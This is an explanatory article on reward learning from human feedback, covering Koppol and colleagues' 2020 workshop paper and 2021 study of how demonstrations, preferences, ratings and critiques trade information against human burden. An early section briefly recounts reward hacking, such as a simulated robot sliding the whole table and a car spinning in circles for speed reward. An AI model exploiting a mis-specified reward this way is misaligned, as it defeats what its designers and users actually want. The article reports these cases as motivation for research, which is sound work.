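# Pallavi Koppol's "Iterative Interactive Reward Learning" and the choice of human queries

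## How learning agents chose their questions before 2020

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or other learning agent uses evidence from people to infer a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour so that an agent maximising the score does what the person wants. People can show the agent how to do the task, choose between two of its attempts, correct an attempt or rate it. These kinds of answer differ in how much they teach the agent and how much trouble they cause the person. In July 2020 Pallavi Koppol, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University addressed the choice among them in a workshop paper, "Iterative Interactive Reward Learning". By then much of the field shared one mathematical method, and several groups had tried to combine kinds of answer or pick better questions.

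### Learning a reward instead of writing one

Engineers can also write a reward function by hand. The results are sometimes absurd, because the agent maximises exactly that function, which rarely covers everything its author cared about. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, recall a simulated robot that had to slide a block across a table and learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car that earned reward for speed and learned to spin in circles. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that a reward for high average speed, meant to keep traffic flowing, could lead cars to block motorway on-ramps. Designers usually respond by watching what went wrong, editing the function and training the agent again. This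 takes time and requires expertise that many specialists in medicine or energy management lack.

Even a careful designer cannot know what each user wants. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Households will differ on how far it should stay from obstacles and how fast it should move, so the robot has to learn what each one prefers.

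Each request the robot makes of the person is a query, and the format of the request is its interaction type. In a demonstration, the person steers the robot's arm through the job. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here one complete trip from the table to the sink. For a preference, the robot presents two trajectories and the person picks the better one. In a correction, the person changes part of a trajectory that the robot proposed, for example by pushing the arm away from the wine glasses. In a critique, the person marks which part of the trip was good or bad, such as the moment when the plate swung over the glasses. In a binary rating, the person gives the whole trip a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

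### The shared method

The method starts from features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory such as speed or distance from the glasses. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here Φ(ξ) lists the feature values and w lists the weights, which express how much the person cares about each feature. Learning the reward function then means learning w.

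Suppose there are only two features, speed and clearance from the glasses, and each scores 0 or 1 on each trip. A cautious owner has a weight of 1 for speed and 2.4 for clearance, while a hurried owner has 2.4 for speed and 1 for clearance. A slow trip that stays well clear of the glasses is worth 2.4 to the cautious owner and 1 to the hurried one. A fast trip close to the glasses is worth 1 to the cautious owner and 2.4 to the hurried one.

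The robot does not know which owner it has, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. With two candidates and no evidence, each gets a probability of one half. Real systems spread the probability over a continuous range of weights and approximate the distribution with samples.

To learn from an answer, the robot also needs a model of how people answer. The standard one treats the person as noisily rational: better options are more likely choices, exponentially so, but mistakes happen. For a query Q that offers several trajectories, the probability that a person with weights w picks trajectory ξₖ is

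$$P(\xi_k \mid Q, w) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_k))}{\sum_{\xi \in Q} \exp(\beta R(\xi))}$$

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of a mistake approaches zero. At β = 1, the probability of picking the slow, wide trip is about 0.80 for the cautious owner and about 0.20 for the hurried owner.

After each answer, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each candidate by the probability that such a person would have given this answer, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If the owner picks the wide trip, "cautious" rises from 50% to 80%. A second answer in the same direction raises it to about 94%. Researchers still use this method. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with the same weighted sum and exponential formula, then adds that people attend to only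 some of the features at once.

### Do people answer like this?

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that people do not follow the exponential formula, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. They describe real feedback as personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may give near-perfect demonstrations of a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor assessing the output of a medical system may take more care than someone talking to a phone. People also learn during a session, and their energy and motivation vary, but the usual model of them stays the same throughout.

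*LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) describes a specific case where the formula goes wrong. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with equal rewards. The formula gives each side a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right, nearly identical to the first, the predicted probability of going left drops to 0.25, even though the new paths make no difference that a person would care about. This problem should affect demonstrations more than preferences, because a demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories, many of which are nearly identical.

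Systematic bias is a further difficulty. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. Their method lowers β for individual answers that look biased. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with known biases and found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality damaged the inferred reward far more than the differences between the biases did. One of their simulated people is short-sighted and heads for a small reward nearby because the large one is out of view. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

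Defenders can reply, first, that the formula assumes very little. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we specify how far a person falls short of the best option on average, the exponential formula is the only distribution that assumes nothing else, and a larger shortfall gives a lower β. This justifies the formula as a way to represent our ignorance about the person, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

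Two mathematical results also offer some reassurance. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the expected squared error in the learned weights is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, provided that the choice probabilities change smoothly with the weights in a certain way. Without that condition, they constructed tiny biases that ruin the inference. For pairwise choices, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when answers do not follow the formula, fitting it still recovers the closest match that the model allows. If the answers share a bias, the closest match will probably have it too.

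The most practical defence comes from Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They estimated β separately for each interaction type by asking people to pursue a reward that the researchers already knew. Compared with a default of β = 1, the fitted value improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted or who fixed on the most intense moment of an experience, but not from over-optimistic ones. In a study with seven participants, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard to give, and did not harm learning from preferences. Overestimating β was much worse than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistakes as evidence of what the person wants.

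On this evidence, the model is a reasonable approximation when researchers have measured β, but it is risky to use when they have just set β to 1. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use simple models because these keep learning tractable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the deeper objection that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function. If that is right, no value of β will fix the model.

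### What a question is worth

With a model of the answers in hand, the robot can estimate the value of a query before putting it to anyone. Information gain is the expected fall, in bits, in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function once a query is answered. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

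The robot in the earlier example has two equally likely owners, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty. If it asks for a preference, which the owner answers correctly 80% of the time, it ends up 80% sure whatever the answer. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.8), or 0.722 bits, so the robot gains 0.278 bits. If it instead asks for a demonstration that points to the right hypothesis 95% of the time, 0.286 bits of uncertainty remain and it gains 0.714 bits.

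If the learner asks for the preference and gets an answer, a second preference of the same quality could confirm or cancel the first, and would gain only 0.182 bits on average. A demonstration at this point would gain 0.492 bits, down from 0.714. If the demonstration had come first, a preference after it would have gained only 0.056 bits. The value of a query depends on what earlier answers have established, so the learner chooses again at each step.

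The demonstration wins every time in this example, as long as nobody counts what it costs the owner to give one.

### Combining kinds of answer

In 2016, Arenz and Neumann's *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback* combined several kinds of human feedback in a single calculation. They started with a standard method for learning from demonstrations and added the other kinds of feedback as constraints. If a person preferred one trajectory to another, the preferred one had to receive at least as high a learned reward. Star ratings worked similarly, with a boundary between each rating and the next. The method could also use exact reward values when an instrument supplied them.

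Arenz and Neumann tested this on a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square, with artificial answers computed from the true reward. After two demonstrations, adding enough of any one of the other kinds of feedback brought the learned reward close to the true one. This took a lot of feedback, however, and of ten thousand preferences, only about sixty influenced the result. They had drawn the trajectories at random, and concluded that such data provide little information. They left the search for more informative data to future work.

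Three years later, Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations with preferences in a system called DemPref. The order is fixed in advance: DemPref first uses a demonstration to narrow down the plausible weights, then asks for preferences, selecting queries by how much it expects the answers to rule out. They reasoned that a demonstration provides a lot of information but is imprecise, since people find robot arms hard to steer, whereas a preference provides little information but is accurate.

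In simulation, ten preference questions after one demonstration worked as well as 30 without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in a reaching task for a robot arm. But in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, starting with three worked less well than starting with one.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preferences. They judged that the second method produced the better robot and said they would rather use it again (p = 0.0201 on both questions). But they did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled to steer the arm. Several complained about the wait, since the system needed about 45 seconds to generate each question.

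### Questions that people can answer

Palan and colleagues had chosen their preference questions by volume removal, a popular rule that selects the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. Bıyık and colleagues, an overlapping team, found a flaw in it. To learn how fast the plate robot should move, on a scale from 0 to 10 metres per second, the rule may propose a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but no one can see the difference between the two speeds. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a choice between two identical trajectories counts as a perfect question under this rule.

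They replaced it with information gain, which they rewrote as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\, H(q \mid w, Q)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer q the person will give. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible weights. A good question has an answer that is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give, so a choice between two identical trajectories now scores zero.

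The paper also gives a rule for when to stop. Each query has a cost c(Q), which is subtracted from its information gain, and the robot stops asking as soon as the result is negative for every available query. It is safe to stop there because answers bring diminishing returns, as in the fall from 0.278 to 0.182 bits above. If the plate robot could ask only preference queries, and each cost 0.2 bits, it should ask one and then stop. The rule is awkward to apply because someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

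Fifteen participants tested the new information-gain objective in two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and twelve tested it with a real robot arm. They answered 30 questions in each sequence, 15 from each method in shuffled order. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05). Because the number of questions was fixed, the stopping rule was not tested with people. Its tests used simulated people and assigned each question a cost computed from the trajectories, which was higher for pairs that differed in several features at once.

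### One formula for every interaction type

Bıyık and colleagues asked only preference questions. To compare a preference with a demonstration or a correction, a learner needs to describe them in the same terms. Jeon and colleagues did this by treating every answer as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody lists the options, and translating each option into a trajectory that the reward function can score. The same noisily rational formula then applies to every type of answer.

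| Interaction type | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory that was possible | The trajectory shown |
| Preference | The two trajectories on offer | The one picked |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Critique (a hypothetical case in the paper) | Every stretch of the trajectory of a given length | The stretch picked as best |
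| Binary rating | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up: the robot's trajectory. Down: the one the person had expected |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses the scheme to set out six kinds of feedback. The scheme also covers things people do without meaning to teach, such as switching a robot off in alarm.

Once all types of feedback share a formula, the learner can calculate the expected information gain of each and request the most informative. Jeon and colleagues tested a simplified version in gridworlds, with demonstrations and preferences from simulated people who never made mistakes. Demonstrations were the better choice early on and preferences later, the same order that Palan and colleagues had fixed by hand. The absence of mistakes may partly explain this order. When Ghosal and colleagues varied β, demonstrations were more informative at high values, but preferences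 were more informative for very error-prone people.

Jeon and colleagues note that types of feedback may differ in cost, such as human time, and that including these costs in the calculation would be straightforward, but they did not do so. Bıyık and colleagues had a cost term, but they used it to choose among preferences and to decide when to stop asking, not to choose between interaction types. A learner in early 2020 could therefore work out that a demonstration would teach it more than twice as much as a preference, but it had no figure for how much more work the demonstration would be for the person.

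## The 2020 workshop paper and the trade-off it addresses

Koppol was a doctoral student when she started working on this problem. On 23 April 2020 she gave a short talk on human-centred interactive learning at a Carnegie Mellon symposium on AI and social good. On 1 July the HARP Lab, Admoni's research group, announced that a workshop at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning had accepted "Iterative Interactive Reward Learning". The paper's text is hard to find, and the announcements don't describe its method or results.

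The workshop's format partly explains the thin record. It was held online, and the organisers published no proceedings, though they offered to link to papers from their website. Each paper had its own channel on a chat server, where participants could watch a short video and question the authors. The research track was for new work of up to four pages, excluding references and appendices, and a second track was for papers already accepted elsewhere. The lab's announcement doesn't mention a track, but its news lists no earlier acceptance for the paper, so the research track is more likely. For that track, the organisers wanted novel ideas or results and welcomed works in progress and position papers as well as finished studies, so acceptance doesn't show that a method had been tested on people.

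A year later, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared how people experience different interaction types. They called their study a necessary step towards understanding the trade-off between how informative an interaction is expected to be and how well a person can answer.

### A workshop about power

The workshop had a political purpose. Its organisers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), objected in *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning* that the designers of a machine-learning system usually have far more power over it than the people it affects. People often have no way to contest a model's classification of them. The organisers argued that fairness research often favours centralised solutions, which give designers still more power. They wanted methods that let affected people shape a system's goals, and they hoped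 to get beyond tools for participation to "a redesign of power dynamics".

Reward learning arguably fits that programme. The organisers' list of topics included preference elicitation, or finding out what people want, in systems that allocate resources. One organiser, Smitha Milli, had co-written Jeon and colleagues' framework, which treats every kind of feedback as a choice. The event also had a small link to AI safety, because the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $370 for it under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

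When the plate-carrying robot learns its reward function, the household's answers set the weights, so the household doesn't have to live with a function written by a designer. But if the robot accepts only demonstrations, an owner with a hand tremor will teach it badly, and it will serve that owner worse than it would serve a nimble neighbour. If the robot detects the difficulty and switches to an easier kind of question, the owner has more influence over what it does.

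### The learner still decides what to ask

However, the owner's influence is limited, even with easier questions, because the designer chose the features before the first question. Suppose the owner carries plates slowly because a baby is asleep next door. If noise is not among the features, the robot will attribute the slow trip to a dislike of speed, and it will keep moving slowly when the baby is out.

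The learner also controls the questions themselves, to a degree that depends on the interaction type. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, rate each type by the best question of that type that the learner could ask:

$$\Phi_i = \max_{q \in Q_i} \left[ H(w) - \mathbb{E}_c\, H(w \mid c) \right]$$

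Here Qᵢ is the set of possible questions of type i, c is the person's answer, and the bracket is the information gain. The sets differ greatly in size. If the robot has 100 feasible trajectories from its current position, it can form 4,950 pairs for a preference question, and it can ask for a rating or a correction of any of the 100. But there is only one possible demonstration question, since the robot asks the person to show it what to do.

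An owner can respond to a request for a demonstration with any trajectory, but a preference question allows only two answers, both chosen by the robot. A robot that avoids asking for demonstrations to spare the owner trouble may therefore take away the owner's best chance to show it something it had not considered.

Cui and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. A warehouse robot asks a worker to rank two ways of gripping an object, and both are equally bad. The worker struggles to choose and has no way to tell the robot how it should grip the object. The standard formula for preferences has the same blind spot, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the answer:

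$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)]\right)}$$

Subtracting 100 from both rewards doesn't change the probability. An owner who finds both trips excellent will give the same answers as one who finds both appalling, provided the gap between the two rewards is the same.

This complaint is the title of another paper at the workshop, *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines algorithms that assign students to schools. The paper argues that satisfying individual preferences may hold back social justice when resources are limited. It accepts that these preferences are a useful signal, but calls for more expressive and inclusive forms of democratic participation. The argument about scarcity applies only weakly to a robot in a private kitchen, since one household's cautious robot takes nothing from the neighbors. It would apply more strongly to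 a robot shared by a hospital ward, because helping one patient would leave less time for the others.

Sharing also raises the question of whose answers count. Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos (2020), in *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, addressed this for committees deciding which patients should get scarce treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their system collects individuals' preferences and recommends a compromise policy to the group. A learner that models a single teacher does not combine preferences in this way. If two people live with the plate robot and only one answers its questions, the robot will treat that person's wishes as the household's.

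How serious these objections are depends on what participation is for. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) observe that participatory approaches are gaining momentum, partly because people expect them to make AI more inclusive and trustworthy, but that it is unclear what meaningful participation involves. If it means that a person's wishes affect how a machine behaves, considerate questions clearly help. By the workshop's more demanding standard, they help only a little, because they make it easier for people to express preferences only about matters that a designer has already listed. Some improvements would be easy, such as accepting "neither" as an answer or letting the owner choose the interaction type. Letting the owner add a feature, such as noise, would shift more power to the owner but is harder to build.

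### Three ways to weigh gain against burden

A designer who wants to reduce the burden on people still has to decide how to include it in the calculation. This example is an illustration, not the formula from Koppol's paper. It uses the two questions from the earlier calculation, a preference that gains 0.278 bits and a demonstration that gains 0.714 bits. It assumes that the preference takes the owner 5 seconds, the demonstration takes 20 seconds, and time is the only burden.

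The learner could ignore the time t and maximise the gain G, maximise the gain per second G/t, or subtract a penalty λ for each second and maximise G − λt. The table uses λ = 0.02 bits per second. Its last column is for a tired owner, whose demonstrations point to the right hypothesis 80% of the time instead of 95%.

| Rule | Preference | Demonstration | Demonstration by a tired owner |
|---|---|---|---|
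| Gain (bits) | 0.278 | 0.714 | 0.278 |
| Gain per second | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Gain minus price of time | 0.178 | 0.314 | −0.122 |

With a fresh owner, the demonstration scores highest on gain alone, the preference scores highest on gain per second, and the demonstration scores highest on gain minus a time penalty. The two rules that account for burden therefore select different queries from the same gains and times.

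Under the subtraction rule, the choice of question depends on λ, the number of bits subtracted for each second a question takes. The demonstration gains 0.436 bits more than the preference but takes 15 seconds longer, so the rule selects it when λ is below about 0.029. Above that value the rule selects the preference, and above about 0.056 neither question is worth asking. Raising λ from 0.02 to 0.03 therefore switches the robot from asking for a demonstration to asking for a preference.

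Dividing by time avoids having to decide how many bits a second is worth, but the resulting rate describes only the next question. Each further preference teaches the robot less, with the gain falling from 0.278 bits to 0.182, then 0.133 and 0.097 on average. Four preferences together gain about 0.69 bits in 20 seconds, slightly less than one demonstration gains in the same time. Extending the initial rate of 0.056 bits per second over those 20 seconds would wrongly put preferences far ahead.

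Preferences do better if the learner can stop early. The first two answers take 10 seconds. They agree 68% of the time, and the robot can then identify its owner with about 94% confidence. If they disagree, it is back at even odds and can ask another pair. On average it needs just under 15 seconds to reach 94% confidence, compared with 20 seconds for a demonstration that gives 95%. This assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. An owner who misjudges distances on a screen may make the same mistake every time, in which case asking again adds little information.

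Dividing is also risky when the burden is something other than time. Suppose people rate the effort of a question on a scale that starts at 1, and give the preference a 2 and the demonstration a 4. The demonstration scores higher, with 0.179 bits per point against 0.139. If the same scale starts at 0, the ratings become 1 and 3, and the preference scores higher, with 0.278 against 0.238, even though the effort is the same. Under the subtraction rule, renumbering doesn't affect the choice between the two questions because it lowers both ratings by the same amount, but it can still change when the learner stops asking.

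### When the questions wear people out

When the owner is tired, the demonstration does not rank first under any of the three rules. At 80% accuracy, a demonstration teaches the robot no more than a preference does and takes four times as long. Once the learner subtracts a penalty for time, the demonstration has negative value, so the robot should not ask for it even if no other question is available.

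If we subtract 0.02 bits for each second a query takes, even a drop in the demonstration's accuracy from 95% to about 91% removes its advantage over the preference question. Information gain is very sensitive to errors when answers are nearly always right, so a small loss of concentration can matter more than several extra seconds. This assumes that the owner still answers preference questions as well as before, which a tired person may not.

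A learner that plans several questions ahead should take this into account. Cui and colleagues point out that how an agent asks affects the teacher's answers, which then inform the agent's later behaviour. A demanding question early in the session could yield enough information to justify the effort and still leave the owner too tired to answer the next five properly. None of the three rules accounts for this, because each scores one question at a time and treats the owner's accuracy as fixed.

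The calculation can therefore include burden either as a penalty on each question or through the accuracy that the learner expects from the answer. Using accuracy alone is easier in practice, since researchers can measure errors and need not decide what a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues had already moved in this direction by favouring questions that people can answer with confidence. Koppol and colleagues also make much of their case in terms of data quality, arguing that fatigue and cognitive load (the share of working memory that a task takes up) can lower the quality of the data people provide.

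But giving answers can be a burden even when the answers stay accurate. A conscientious owner might give excellent demonstrations for an hour and hate every minute of it. If tiredness counts only as lost accuracy, the robot has no reason to stop as long as the answers stay good, and the most conscientious people will get the most work. A designer who thinks the owner's time matters in itself also needs to include a penalty for using it, even if the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

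The times in the example are guesses too. When Koppol and colleagues had people land a simulated spacecraft, choosing between two videos took longer than giving a demonstration. If we swap the times in the example, so that the demonstration takes 5 seconds and the preference takes 20, the demonstration ranks first under all three rules.

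## 2021: measuring what each kind of question costs people

In 2021, Koppol and colleagues presented measurements of the burden that different types of questions place on people at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They observed that designers often choose a type of question for how much it teaches the learner, without examining how people experience it. To keep the comparison manageable, they sorted the types into four groups and tested one from each.

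### The teacher as a decision-maker

Most reward-learning methods treat the person as a source of answers with a fixed tendency to make mistakes. Koppol and colleagues instead described a teaching session as a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly, changes its surroundings with each action and tries to earn reward. Usually the robot is the agent. In their version it is the teacher, and the process has four parts:

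$$(S_U, A_U, \mathcal{T}, R)$$

The states S_U are the learner's current settings, as far as the teacher can see them. The actions A_U are the answers that the interaction type allows, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The transition 𝒯 is how the learner changes after an answer, and the teacher may not understand this change. The reward R rises as the learner's output gets closer to what the teacher wants. If the plate robot's owner gives it a thumbs-down for swinging a plate over the glasses, the robot adjusts its weights, and the owner faces a slightly different robot at the next question.

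This model separates the interaction type from the learning algorithm, so the same analysis applies whether the answers go to a neural network or a weighted sum of features. It also allows for teachers who make poor choices because the task is demanding. However, its state includes only the learner's settings, not the teacher's fatigue, so it can't predict when someone will start making mistakes. The experiment did not test the model, because participants worked through prepared material and no learner changed in response to their answers.

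### Four features and four groups

Koppol and colleagues described each interaction type by four features. Query size is the number of the learner's actions the person must consider. Response size is the number of actions the person gives back. Intervention options are the ways the person can choose which steps of a trajectory to respond to, with a value of zero if they must respond to the whole trajectory. Response choices are the different answers available.

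The table applies their formulas to an illustrative landing of ten steps, with four possible controls at each step.

| Interaction type | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Response choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Binary rating | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Preference | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ranking of four landings | 40 | 4 | 0 | 4! = 24 |
| Correction of three steps | 10 | 3 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 4³ = 64 |
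| Critique | 10 | 0 to 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

These numbers determine the groups. In Showing, which consists of demonstrations, the learner presents nothing and the person supplies the whole trajectory. In Evaluating, which covers corrections and critiques, the person can respond to individual steps. In the other two groups, the person responds to complete trajectories. The learner presents several at once in Sorting, for a preference or a ranking, and one in Categorizing, for a binary rating or another label. Switching a robot off also counts as a critique, since it marks everything up to that moment as allowed and everything after it as forbidden.

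Koppol and colleagues expected larger responses and more response choices to increase cognitive load and reduce usability and performance. The number of choices also limits how much a learner can gain, because an answer picked from n possibilities conveys at most log₂ n bits. In the ten-step landing, a binary rating or a preference can convey at most 1 bit, a ranking of four about 4.6, a critique 10 and a demonstration 20. Real answers convey less, but if the expectation is right, the interaction types that can teach a learner most should also be the hardest for people, with demonstrations the hardest of all.

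### Landing a spacecraft and captioning pictures

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed data from the 144 who completed the study properly. Half worked on a simulated lunar lander and half on picture captions. Everyone answered five questions of each of the four interaction types. The researchers balanced the order of the types across participants so that practice and tiredness would not give any one type an advantage.

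In the lander task, the craft had to land upright between two flag posts. For Showing, participants flew it with the keyboard. For Categorizing, they rated a video of a landing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and for Sorting, they picked the better of two videos. For Evaluating, they marked the best part of one video with a two-ended slider. The researchers had prepared the landings in the videos by hand, with equal numbers of successes and failures.

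The captioning task used 20 photographs. Participants typed a one-word caption, gave a computer-generated caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two captions, or marked the squares of a grid that best justified a given caption.

To measure mental load during the questions, the researchers gave participants a second task, pressing a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. People should react more slowly when the main task takes up their attention. After each set of five questions, participants rated their mental effort and frustration on nine-point scales, and the format's complexity and ease of use on five-point scales. The researchers also timed every answer, asked participants how confident they were in it, and had them rank the four question types at the end.

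### What participants found hard

The table gives the statistically significant differences. F and χ² are the test statistics for an overall difference among the four types, and every overall difference had p < 0.001.

| Measure | Lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Evaluating highest; Sorting above Categorizing | Evaluating highest |
| Reaction to the circle | Showing slower than Categorizing (F = 6.57) | Evaluating faster than all others (F = 20.04) |
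| Time to answer | Evaluating longest; Sorting longer than Showing and Categorizing (F = 28.79) | Evaluating longest (F = 166.29) |
| Confidence in each answer | Showing and Categorizing above Sorting and Evaluating (χ² = 49.24) | Showing highest, then Categorizing, then Sorting and Evaluating (χ² = 102.91) |
| Frustration | Evaluating highest (χ² = 27.07) | Evaluating highest (χ² = 50.94) |
| Needless complexity | Evaluating highest (χ² = 41.68) | Evaluating highest; Sorting above Categorizing (χ² = 69.30) |
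| Ease of use | Evaluating lowest (χ² = 33.14) | Evaluating lowest (χ² = 54.19) |

The table omits the statistics for mental effort because the published ones look like a misprint. The paper gives χ² = 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ for the lander and 4.44 × 10⁻¹⁵ for captions, both with p < 0.001. A χ² value near zero would mean almost no difference among the question types, and p < 0.001 requires a value above 16 here. The numbers are probably p-values printed as χ² values. As p-values, they would correspond to χ² values of about 63 and 70, in line with the other ratings. The comparisons between individual types come from separate tests, so the error doesn't affect them.

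Demonstrations did much better than expected, despite having by far the most response choices. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts. Someone flying the lander does not consider a million possible landings, and someone captioning a picture does not go through every word they know. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to how many a person considers.

The other three types came out in the expected order, with Categorizing easiest and Evaluating hardest, but the number of choices can't fully explain this order either. A preference and a binary rating both have two possible answers. The taxonomy gives a preference a response size of two only because it counts the answer as a complete ordering of two items, even though the person makes one choice. The more obvious difference is that the person has to consider two landings to give a preference, which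 also helps explain why preferences took longer.

In the lander task, preferences took longer than demonstrations and left people less confident (p < 0.01 for both). Rated effort did not differ significantly between the two. Koppol and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the common assumption that Sorting and Evaluating are easier on people because they require fewer inputs.

### The easiest question is not always the favourite

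In the lander task, participants' overall order of preference was Showing, Sorting, Categorizing, Evaluating. In the caption task, it was Categorizing, Sorting, Showing, Evaluating. The researchers worked out these orders with a Condorcet method, which compares the options in pairs and favours those that more people rank higher.

Surprisingly, participants in the lander task preferred Sorting to Categorizing, even though they rated it as more effort, took longer over it and were less confident in their answers. Perhaps a binary rating felt too crude for a landing that was neither good nor terrible. Flying the lander is also a game, which may have made Showing more popular. A learner that minimised effort would ask these people for binary ratings, even though they would rather be asked for preferences.

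Showing went from first place to third when the task changed from flying to typing captions, so a designer can't assume that a ranking from one task applies to another.

### Did Evaluating really cause the highest load?

Koppol and colleagues report that Evaluating caused the most cognitive load in both tasks. The ratings of mental effort support this, but the reaction times do not. In the captioning task, participants reacted to the pink circle faster during Evaluating than during any other type of question (p < 0.01), which would normally indicate the lowest load.

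The researchers suggest that because participants spent longer on the demanding questions, they may have had more opportunities to respond to the circle, which could have affected their reaction times. The researchers add that unknown factors may also influence how much effort people feel they are making.

The explanation is plausible for captions. Someone marking squares on a grid may have time to watch the circle, while someone giving a quick thumbs-up may still be taking in the picture when the circle changes. The explanation is less convincing for the lander, where evaluating also took the longest but reactions during it were not significantly faster than during the other types.

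Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, found that researchers usually design a new second task for each study and rarely check that it measures what they intend. She also warns that a main task involving movement tends to disturb a second task that requires movement too. This could affect the lander result, in which participants reacted more slowly during Showing than during Categorizing. During Showing, they were steering with the keyboard and had to press another key for the circle, so the delay may reflect the physical demands of steering as much as mental effort.

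Even so, a second task often works. Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, reviewed 87 experiments and found that second-task results generally agreed with people's own ratings when researchers used both. The captioning result is therefore unusual, but Koppol and colleagues cite a 2008 study by DeLeeuw and Mayer in which measures of load also disagreed. DeLeeuw and Mayer argued that different measures capture different kinds of load. The entry for their study in FORRT's replication database, *A comparison of three measures of cognitive load*, lists one successful replication, from 2020.

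Darejeh and colleagues conclude that no single method fully captures load and recommend combining several, as the 2021 study did. That study provides strong evidence that people found Evaluating slow, frustrating and mentally tiring, but much weaker evidence that it takes up the most working memory. The claim that Showing was among the types that imposed the least load also calls for caution, because the lander reaction times suggest the opposite.

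### How far the results extend

Koppol and colleagues chose the simplest useful version of each type because they assumed that even these versions would show differences. They tested preferences between two options but not longer rankings, and binary ratings but not finer scales. They did not test corrections, so the poor result for Evaluating comes only from critiques.

Some of the participants' frustration may also have come from the particular kind of critique they were asked to give. In the ten-step example, a person who can mark any combination of steps has 1,024 possible answers, but a slider that selects one continuous stretch allows only 55. Half the landings had failed, and participants still had to find the best part of each. In the captioning task, they marked parts of the photograph rather than parts of the learner's behaviour. An owner who pushes a robot's arm away from the wine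 glasses is doing something more natural, and may find it much easier.

Keyboard control probably made demonstrations easier than they would be with a physical robot. In an earlier study by Merker and colleagues, twelve people corrected a robot by moving its arm through the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares their scores on a standard workload questionnaire with those of twelve other people who answered preference questions. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the preference questions and 31.7 for moving the arm (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.205) and shrank when physical demand was left out. With groups this small, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in mental effort. An experiment in a web browser could not have detected the large difference in physical demand.

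The sessions were also short, with five questions of each type, and the participants were online workers with an average age of about 27. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an older person would feel after an hour with a household robot.

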